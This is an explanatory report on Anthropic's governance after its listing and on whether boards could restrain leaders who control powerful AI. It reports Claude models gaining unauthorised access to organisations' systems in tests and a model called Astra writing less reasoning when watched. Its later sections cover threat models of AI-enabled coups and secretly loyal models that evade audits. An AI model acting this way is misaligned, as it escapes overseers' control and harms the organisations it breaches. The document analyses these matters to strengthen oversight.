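| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and staff | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
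| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Only what the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited special matters | No |

General matters include electing the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Class N also includes 846.8 million shares that Anthropic put into its Public Benefit Fund, so the fund can benefit from the company's growth without adding to anyone's votes. A Class N share becomes a one-vote Class A share if its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

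According to Zvi, employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more say to employees who have given up the most personal gain, but also to early employees, who had the most to pledge.

Zvi's conclusion about overruling the Trust is one reader's summary of a long filing, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes Class E's voting rights only as covering "limited matters". The founders' power to weaken the Trust depends on the exact majorities required. If employees must approve a change as a separate class, the founders have to persuade them, but if the charter pools the two groups' votes, the founders might need only a few employees to agree. Either way, Anthropic has given its staff a formal role in a kind of dispute that OpenAI's staff settled in 2023 by threatening to leave.

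### Seven founders, four votes

The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. Each of the seven has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority of four normally decides. Some decisions need a higher threshold, according to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site that examined the final prospectus.

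The number of votes the Class F share carries depends on how many the Class A shares carry. If the Class A shares carry 1 billion votes, the Class F share carries about 1.004 billion, and if Anthropic doubles the number of Class A shares, the Class F share's votes double too. Unlike Page and Brin, Anthropic's founders therefore don't need non-voting shares to avoid dilution. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its shareholders to approve the arrangement before the listing. The founders of Palantir, a data-analysis company, also hold shares with a variable number of votes.

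The founders have ordinary shares as well. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each kept about 3.2% of the Class A shares after selling some in the offering, which gives each of them 1.6% of the total votes. Their combined voting power is therefore

50.1% + (7 × 1.6%) = 61.3%,

slightly more than Zuckerberg's 60.8% at Meta. This overstates their unity, because each founder can vote their own shares as they like. But four founders who agree can win a general vote with the Class F share alone, even if the other three and every public shareholder oppose them.

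If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share's votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if six founders remain and split 3–3 over a shareholder proposal that 60% of the Class A votes support, the Class F votes also divide 60–40 and the proposal passes. Public shareholders can therefore decide a general vote only when the founders are deadlocked.

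The founders can keep this control with very little equity. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, and Lichtenberg reports that they could give away 98% and still keep their say over the Class F share. If they gave away 98% of their current holdings, the seven would together own about 0.45% of the Class A shares and bear less than half a cent of every dollar that Class A holders lost. But the pledges also reduce how much a founder gains personally from rushing out a profitable model, so the usual worry about small stakes applies less clearly here than at Google or Meta.

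### Who could dismiss Amodei or sell the company?

The Trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but it can elect directors who will and remove directors who won't. If it has filled all four of its seats on the seven-member board, its appointees have enough votes to dismiss him without the other three directors. If one of those four seats is empty, a 3–3 vote would leave him in office, because a motion needs a majority to pass. Zvi also calls one of the Trust's seats "trickier" than the rest, so the Trust may have less control over that seat.

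Dismissing Amodei as chief executive would not remove him from the board. The Class F share carries the right to fill the three seats that the Trust does not choose, and four founders could keep re-electing him to one of them. But three directors are too few to reinstate him as chief executive, so he has less legal protection than Zuckerberg or Musk.

| Decision | The Trust | Four founders acting through Founder LLC | Public shareholders |
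|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | Only through directors it elects | No | No |
| Replace a director the Trust chose | Yes | No | No |
| Replace one of the other directors | No | Yes | No |
| Approve a sale of the company | No vote, but its directors can refuse to propose one | Yes, unless Founder LLC's rules require more of them | No |

A sale normally needs the consent of both the Trust's directors and the founders. Under Delaware law the board must approve a merger before shareholders vote on it, so the Trust's directors could block a merger the founders wanted, and the founders could vote down one the directors proposed. A hostile bidder who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the general votes. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders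 to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

The Trust has no vote on releasing a model. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them. Replacing them is a drastic step for a dispute about one product, and it could easily come too late. Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the October filing were Narasimhan and Liddell.

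The Trust's appointees do not depend on Amodei for their seats, unlike the directors of Meta or SpaceX, but they may have a financial interest that trustees lack. A charitable fund that Hastings established expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering, although any gain would go to charity. The Trust has not yet had a public dispute with the founders, so nobody knows whether its appointees would use their independence, or how they would vote if the whole founding team threatened to leave.

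### The president on the nominating committee

Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because the Trust can elect most of its board. This exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, as Reuters reported in an article carried by KSL. She also chairs the board.

Strangely, a trust meant to be independent of management has made it easier for management to help choose directors. Meta qualifies for the same exemption but keeps its nominating committee fully independent. Daniela Amodei cannot appoint the Trust's directors through this committee. But part-time trustees may look to the company for suggestions, which would let a founder help decide whom they consider. Anthropic could avoid this by letting the trustees run their own search.

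### When the founders leave

Founder control has no fixed end date. Under the final prospectus, the process of ending it starts once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as eligible members for 90 consecutive days. After another 450 days, or about a year and a half in total, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end founder control.

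Three founders are enough to keep the share in place, and if only three remained, two would be a majority. If Dario and Daniela Amodei were among those three, the siblings could direct 50.1% of the general votes. The founders cannot extend their control through their heirs, as Musk could at SpaceX, because only the original seven are counted, but all seven could remain for decades.

Fisch and Solomon prefer this kind of clause because it depends on an event instead of a date. It covers a founder who leaves, but not one who stays too long or changes for the worse. Its effect also depends on who remains eligible. If a founder who becomes a part-time adviser still qualifies, founder control could last long after most of the seven have stopped running the company.

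Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders will elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Class E expires at the same time, according to Zvi. The board will also divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. These staggered terms would slow any attempt by investors to win the seats open to them, but those seats would be a minority while the Trust kept its share. Staggered terms would matter much more if the Trust had also lost its power.

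The structure therefore gives the Trust more influence as the founders leave. Zvi thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. He expects it to run Anthropic eventually, though perhaps only after the most important decisions about advanced AI have been made. By then, its members will have chosen their own successors many times. Even if the Class T share passed to someone who did not support the mission, Anthropic's directors would have to follow the provisions on its public purpose, though outsiders could do little to enforce them.

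### Protection from markets, and from correction

Anthropic argues in its draft filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their short-, medium- or long-term financial interests. This goes further than Page's 2004 request that shareholders be patient for the sake of higher profits later, because Anthropic's founders reserve the right to give up profits altogether, for example by withholding a model they consider dangerous.

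There is a good case that public shareholders would not make Anthropic safer. At Alphabet, few investors outside the founders' class supported adding AI oversight to a board committee's duties. Investors like these would be more likely to punish a long delay than to demand one. Lichtenberg also cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with unequal votes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with equal votes trailed by 2.4 points. These figures suggest that unequal votes have not generally hurt investors early on, but the most promising companies are also the ones whose founders can insist on extra votes.

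Founder LLC protects the founders from shareholders' votes, but the company still has to meet its financial commitments. Zvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, while the company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. If the payments were spread evenly over ten years, that money would cover about 20 months of them without any revenue. Anthropic could afford to delay one model for six months, but a long pause across the whole business would be far harder, whoever held the votes.

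The founders may also be wrong about what the mission requires. As Zvi reads the prospectus, their central plan is to have AI do more and more of the work of building better AI, and they claim that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals. Anthropic has promised to admit embedded outside evaluators but does not intend to slow down alone. Someone who thinks this plan is reckless can't vote it down, and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) observes that neither buying shares nor paying for a subscription would change who decides.

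Outsiders also have less legal recourse at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general supervises it on behalf of a charitable mission. The listing makes it easier for shareholders to sue over how the directors balance profit and purpose, but it doesn't make those suits easier to win.

That leaves the Trust, and no outsider can remove its trustees either. Law professor Jesse Fried made a related objection about Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, where an independent board kept authority over the company's social mission after Unilever bought it. He told Fortune (2026) that these directors could do whatever they liked, however much it hurt Unilever. Several US states sold pension holdings worth almost $1 billion in a dispute over the brand's decisions. Fried called the arrangement "ill-considered" and, before OpenAI's nonprofit board, had not expected anyone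 to copy it.

A higher threshold for overriding the Trust addresses its early critics' worry that investors could remove the guardians too easily, but it worsens the problem that worries Fried, which is guardians whom nobody can remove. Letting founders and employees override the Trust avoids giving that power to investors, and pledges to charity limit how much those who use it would profit. But the founders are also the people the Trust is most likely to need to restrain. If they can win over enough employees, as Altman did in 2023, they could remove the trustees' power just as the trustees tried to use it.

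## Could a board restrain a leadership that controls a decisive technology?

Any board that confronts a strong leader faces some version of the danger Anthropic's trustees face. To restrain a chief executive, directors must learn what the executive is doing in time to stop it. They also need the legal authority to stop it and the will to use that authority. Employees must then obey the board, and if the executive resists, a court or government must back the directors before the harm is done.

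If any one of these five conditions fails, the board may be unable to restrain the leadership. As an invented example, suppose each condition has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Making one condition certain raises this only to 41%. A company can therefore have a strict charter and independent directors and still have a weak check on its leader.

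*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time to change the outcome. By this definition, someone who can only warn or publish a report has no control. The paper also separates technical control, which is whether anyone can stop an AI system at all, from institutional control, which is whether someone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. A board can supply only institutional control.

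A decisive technology would give whoever controls it power that rivals, courts or governments could not easily counter. Nobody has shown that any current AI model qualifies, so this section is about systems that companies might build.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the main argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought. They start from the fact that people who seize power have always needed helpers. A general needs soldiers and a president needs officials, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn someone.

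Advanced AI could remove this dependence in three ways. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI project could build hidden loyalties into models that others, including armed forces, later rely on. A few insiders could keep the best systems for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy to themselves, and use them to gain power before anyone else had anything comparable.

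The same reasoning applies to misconduct inside a company. Suppose a chief executive needs fifty employees for an illegal project, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If AI systems do most of the work and the executive needs only three engineers, the chance that nobody reports it rises to 86%. In practice it would be higher, because the executive would choose the three most loyal engineers.

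*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own unreleased models, describes a similar case, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system and use it to pursue personal aims. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is a longer story of this kind. It assumes a power-hungry chief executive, and AI Futures Project leaves readers to judge how dubious that assumption is. These are scenarios, and no executive is known to have tried anything like them.

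### Would the directors find out?

Customers, rivals and independent researchers can test a model once a company releases it. Before then, directors depend on what insiders tell them. A board that reviews each model before release may miss the most important case, because a leader who wants to use a model privately has no reason to release it.

Companies can miss serious incidents even when nobody at the top is hiding them. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Management could hardly have told Anthropic's directors about those incidents before it knew of them itself.

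AI may also give chief executives less reason to confide in their boards. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, Ferreira and Li (2026) model executives who share information with directors partly to get advice, although the same information helps directors judge whether to dismiss them. Suppose the board's advice is worth $5 million to an executive, and the added risk of dismissal costs the executive $3 million. The executive will then share information with the board. But if a private AI adviser supplies most of that advice, leaving the board's contribution worth only $1 million, the executive will withhold information.

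In the model, companies respond by making their boards less independent, because executives are more willing to confide in directors who are unlikely to dismiss them. Executives then share information again, but the directors monitor less and dismiss fewer of them. Giving the board its own AI helps, though not enough to restore the best level of monitoring. Ferreira and Li's result is theoretical, and they do not claim to have measured it in real boardrooms, but it suggests that ordinary AI advice could weaken a board long before anyone builds a decisive technology.

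Directors who use AI to monitor the company remain responsible for the result. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on competent experts, but not those who rely on them blindly. A board that adopts a monitoring system and never checks it again may get little protection. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that directors whose companies use AI to improve AI already risk liability under the duty of oversight. That gives them a reason to ask questions, but any lawsuit would come later, and the privacy case against Meta's directors took seven years to reach trial.

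### Authority, and the will to use it

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared the published safety policies of 12 developers in December 2025 and found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90% on this measure, and Anthropic scored 25%. The other nine scored 10% or less, and in most cases the chief executive kept wide discretion over whether to proceed. The scores are based on written commitments, which may differ from what boards do. Anthropic now has a safety and risk committee.

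At a company with a controlling founder, the directors' authority lasts only as long as the founder tolerates it. Even directors with secure seats may not want to act if a rival is a few months behind, because they may believe that stopping their own leader would give the lead to someone worse. OpenAI's policy allows for this kind of reasoning. Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has let the company relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

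A decisive technology would also make directors afraid to oppose the chief executive. Suppose five of nine directors privately want to dismiss the executive, but each believes that only three others agree. If a vote failed, they would face an angry executive who might soon be more powerful than the board. Each does better by staying quiet, so the executive keeps the job even though a majority favors dismissal. The executive can make this outcome more likely by speaking to directors separately.

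### Would anyone carry out the order?

OpenAI's directors had legal authority in November 2023, but the staff and Microsoft could make that authority useless by leaving together. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, calls such groups "superstakeholders", which supply something the company cannot do without and also hold equity that could make them very rich. According to the chapter, OpenAI and Anthropic protected their missions from ordinary shareholders, who posed little threat, while giving a large financial interest to the employees and suppliers who could stop the company from working.

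If AI systems did most of a company's research, a threat by 700 employees to resign would matter much less. That could help a board, because staff could no longer force it to reinstate someone, but it could also help a dismissed chief executive who no longer needed staff to carry on. The outcome would depend on whose instructions the AI systems followed, and therefore on who held the passwords and how the company had trained the models. Directors who won the legal dispute might still be unable to operate the company's most important system.

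A board would find it even harder to restrain a leader if the company's AI model were secretly loyal to that person. It could dismiss the leader and change every password, but still depend on a model that favoured them. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors who could examine test models only from the outside detected few of the loyalties that researchers had planted.

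For now, AI companies still need their staff, so engineers who refuse an order can slow a chief executive down. According to Infobae, Toner said in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic use AI in more and more stages of their research but do not simply ask a model to improve itself. She also said that many people outside the companies doubt that the work is speeding up as much as insiders believe.

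### How quickly could a court or government act?

If a dismissed executive refuses to leave, a director or shareholder of a Delaware company can ask the Court of Chancery to decide who validly holds the post. The court treats these cases as urgent, but a dispute involving documents and witnesses still usually takes weeks or months. Until it rules, the court can order both sides to keep the business largely as it is.

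Whether a court case is fast enough depends on how quickly the technology is moving. If AI let a research team do ten weeks of work in one, the team would make 80 weeks of ordinary progress during an eight-week case. A temporary order would help only if someone could check that the executive was obeying it.

A government has more force than a board, but it also needs evidence and a legal basis. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic circulated. Under the draft, the federal government could halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a single court in Washington. The government would have to show an imminent risk and prove that no milder measure would work. The order would expire after 45 days, and officials would have to prove the whole case again to renew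 it. States would lose their power to halt a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

One argument for strict limits is that a president could otherwise shut down a company for political reasons. But Wiblin doubts that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would count as imminent under the draft. To ask for help on those terms, a board would need to know exactly what its chief executive was planning, and an executive with exclusive access to the company's best model would be well placed to hide those plans.

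### A removal, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a Delaware company has nine directors. Its chief executive is one of them and holds 20% of the shareholder votes, and no shareholder controls the board. The executive and three engineers have been using an unreleased AI model with its activity logs switched off. A security employee notices that a large amount of computing power is unaccounted for.

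| Day | What happens | How the removal could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The employee tells the director who chairs the safety committee | The employee is afraid to speak or cannot reach a director |
| 1–2 | That director gathers evidence with an outside lawyer | No logs exist, or a colleague warns the executive |
| 3 | The board votes 5–4 to dismiss the executive | One director changes sides, or a faulty notice makes the vote invalid |
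| 3 | Administrators cancel the executive's access | They refuse, or the executive has other credentials and AI agents keep working |
| 4 | The cloud supplier and the bank receive conflicting instructions | They side with the executive or wait for a judge |
| 7 | A judge orders both sides to change nothing important | The executive keeps a copy of the model somewhere the judge doesn't know about |
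| 60 | The court rules for the board | The executive has already done the harm |
| 61 | The executive must obey or face fines and arrest | Officials are unwilling or unable to enforce the order |

The vote on day 3 is hard to arrange without warning the executive. Directors can act without a meeting only if all nine consent in writing, and the executive is one of the nine. They therefore have to call a meeting and notify the executive, and a sudden meeting is a warning even if the notice doesn't mention dismissal.

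If the executive held 60% of the votes instead of 20%, they could end the attempt that day, because a majority holder can usually remove directors by signing a document. Directors may therefore be tempted to hide their plans from such a holder. In *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002), the Court of Chancery cancelled a share issue that directors had used to strip their chief executive of voting control, because they had deliberately concealed the plan from him until the meeting. The court reasoned that with proper warning he could have used his votes to stop them.

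Cancelling the executive's access to the model matters more than anything the lawyers do afterwards. If two administrators who answer to the board can do it within minutes, the executive can still bring a legal complaint but can no longer use the model. If only the executive's own engineers can do it, the directors have to rely on outsiders from day 4.

### Why ordinary power might be enough

Those outsiders may well succeed. AI models run on chips that sit on somebody's land and use somebody's electricity. A cloud supplier could suspend the executive's account on day 4, or a bank could freeze the money that pays for it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes Altman telling an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. A government can go further and send police to the data centre. To escape control, a leader would have to overcome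 the suppliers, the banks and the government before any of them responded.

Knowing how to do something dangerous is also different from being able to do it. Toner said that hundreds of thousands of people in the United States have training relevant to biological weapons, yet attacks are rare, partly because materials are hard to obtain. A chief executive with a brilliant plan for taking power would likewise need equipment and cooperation that other people control.

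A decisive advantage may never arise. Several companies train models of similar ability, so a leader who misused one would face opponents with comparable tools. A reader commenting on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* guessed, with low confidence, that subtle manipulation by a loyal AI would raise the odds of a takeover by a factor of ten at most. That would raise a 1 in 1,000 chance, for example, to about 1 in 100, which would still be alarming for an irreversible event.

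So far, AI leaders have also taken their disputes to court. Gadinis (2026), in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, argues that corporate governance already regulates AI, and uses Musk's failed lawsuit against Altman as his example. But neither Musk nor Altman had a technology that would have let him ignore the court's ruling.

These points make a sudden takeover by a chief executive look unlikely with present technology, but they are less reassuring about a slow one. Suppliers earn money from AI companies and may not want to cut them off because of a boardroom quarrel. Officials may admire the executive or depend on the company's products. Someone would also have to tell the police that there was a reason to surround a data centre.

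AI companies are also becoming better able to withstand outside pressure. Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion from its listing. On the day its shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times reported. The money makes it easier for him to delay a dangerous model, but it could also help him ignore demands to stop, some of which may be justified.

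### Whom would a stronger check serve?

Giving shareholders more control could make the public less safe. Fiduciary duties mainly protect investors, who may gain from a risk that falls on other people. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" to explain why this can happen even when shareholders care about the public.

Suppose a bidder offers $110 for shares that trade at $100, and plans to raise profits by cutting safety tests. An investor with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. She would pay $50,000 to prevent the cuts, but her decision has only a one-in-a-million chance of determining whether the bid succeeds, so refusing to sell is worth five cents to her. She sells, and so does everyone else who reasons the same way. Directors who fear such a bid may cut the tests themselves to keep their jobs.

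A founder with secure votes can resist that pressure, and so can a board that shareholders cannot remove. But freedom from shareholders does not make directors wise or public-spirited. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, criticise OpenAI and Anthropic for letting "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much profit to sacrifice. They conclude that the independent board at Ben & Jerry's harmed investors and achieved the opposite of its mission. A single ice-cream company is weak evidence for predictions about AI, but it is an example of an independent board undermining the mission it was meant to protect.

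Lawsuits are unlikely to correct such guardians. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* examines who could sue the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company could, and so could groups of shareholders who had held enough equity for long enough. But these shareholders, like those of any public benefit corporation, would have little reason to sue over conduct that was profitable but endangered the public.

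If a company controls a decisive technology, its board could itself become the danger. Five directors who could dismiss the chief executive and command the company's AI systems would have very great power. They might remove a cautious executive to move faster, or keep the technology for themselves.

After the OpenAI crisis, the law professor Roberto Tallarita wrote that good corporate governance could help during a transition but could not be "a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks" (quoted in Board Agenda, *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance*, 2023). He warned that once AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to shut it down. Strine (2025), who had approved Google's share settlement as a judge, also argued that outside regulation remains important and that it is dangerous to let corporations undermine it.

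Even if this argument is right, boards are still useful, because directors can act before a law exists and they see information that regulators may not. A regulator's work would also be easier if someone inside the company had a duty to report and the authority to stop a project while officials investigated.

### What each remedy would repair

Most proposed remedies repair one or two of the five conditions.

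| Remedy | What it mainly improves | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Several people must approve sensitive uses | Obedience to the board | The chief executive chooses all of them |
| Auditors report to the board | Directors' knowledge | Directors ignore the findings |
| Outside evaluators work inside the company | Directors' knowledge, if evaluators can reach them | Evaluators can warn but not stop anything |
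| A public body appoints some directors or trustees | Willingness to act | They are outvoted, or serve the politicians who chose them |
| Pay depends on safety | Willingness to act, and staff support | The harm appears after the company has paid |

Requiring several people to approve sensitive uses deals most directly with the danger Davidson and his colleagues describe. They want companies to prevent any one person from secretly directing the most capable systems. A model might need three people's approval before working on hacking tools or switching off its logs. If each approver had a 10% chance of going along with misuse and decided independently, all three would agree only once in a thousand cases. If the chief executive hired and paid all three, their decisions would not be independent, so at least one should answer to the board.

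Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a rocket launch, where each station reports in turn and a single "no-go" stops the countdown. They would also protect anyone who objects, as Toyota protects workers who pull a cord to stop the production line. The same protection would have helped the security employee in the invented case.

Auditors can help directors only if the board chooses them, pays them and hears from them without management in the room. They would need to see the company's training records and activity logs, since outside tests are poor at finding hidden loyalties. With the auditors' report, a board would not have to rely entirely on the chief executive's account, the way OpenAI's directors did in 2023. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that she now wants companies to disclose how they make decisions and let independent testers check whether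 they do what they claim (*Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*).

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Evaluators who work in the building could notice missing logs or unexplained use of computing power that a visiting auditor would not see. But they depend on the company for their access, and their findings need to reach someone with the power to act.

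OpenAI's release of Astra shows the limits of evaluation without the power to delay a release. According to Rodriguez, outside testers found that the model could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The company may have had other good evidence, but a rule requiring the board to review such a finding and vote before the release would have made named people responsible for the decision.

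Rosenbacke and colleagues would have a company start by publishing information, because it can do that alone. It would name the people who can stop a model, say when they received that power, and state whether anyone has ever used or tested it. It would also publish how long it takes to build a system and to check one. Later, a contract could give an outsider the power to stop a project, and a law could make that power hard to withdraw. Only those later steps would give a board firm outside support, because a published promise does not oblige a supplier or a judge to act within hours.

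Public appointments are meant to make directors more willing to restrain the leadership. If a public body chose two of a company's nine directors, their seats would not depend on the founder. They could not dismiss the chief executive by themselves, but they would have a director's right to see company records and could go to court without first persuading a shareholder. Their seats might depend on a politician, however, and Davidson and his colleagues fear that heads of government could also misuse AI. Splitting the appointments between several public bodies would reduce that risk.

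*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews research on companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe. The research suggests that keeping foundation directors somewhat separate from company managers helps protect the mission, and that these companies do best when the directors feel like real owners. Part-time outsiders on short terms may be separate from managers but lack an owner's commitment, and they may also rely on the people they supervise. Whitehead wrote in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, before Anthropic's listing, that the company's trustees had to consult the chief executive on appointments. She also recalled that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis had met the criteria for good governance on paper.

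Companies could also tie employees' pay to safety. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers giving staff more shares if a company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. Staff might then support a board that delayed a risky model. But someone has to measure safety, and a board that has lost interest in the mission could set easy targets. Such awards typically pay out after about three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. Paying out much later would solve that, but researchers could leave for companies that pay sooner.

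### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement with President Trump that combined several of these remedies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have both an internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. Each company is also to have an independent board committee that receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

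The accord could give directors better information. Few developers had a board-level risk committee in 2025. A committee that hears directly from auditors is harder for a chief executive to mislead. The duty to see that problems are fixed could also support a director who wanted to delay a model.

It does much less for the other conditions. The text does not expressly give the committee power to halt a model or dismiss anyone. Zuckerberg can still vote out any director who serves on Meta's committee, and no one but Musk can remove him at SpaceX, which owns xAI. The commitment to prevent unintended hacking targets models that act in unintended ways, so the monitoring may not detect a leader misusing a model that works as instructed.

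The companies also have wide freedom to choose who checks them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" here. Her firm sells AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out. Her concern is still reasonable, because a board gets little independent information if the company can replace a demanding auditor with a more lenient one.

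Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as "self-policing". The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. On 4 October Trump announced a federal task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Until Congress or a state turns the commitments into law, a director whose chief executive ignores the committee must rely on the company's charter and whatever a court can do in time.
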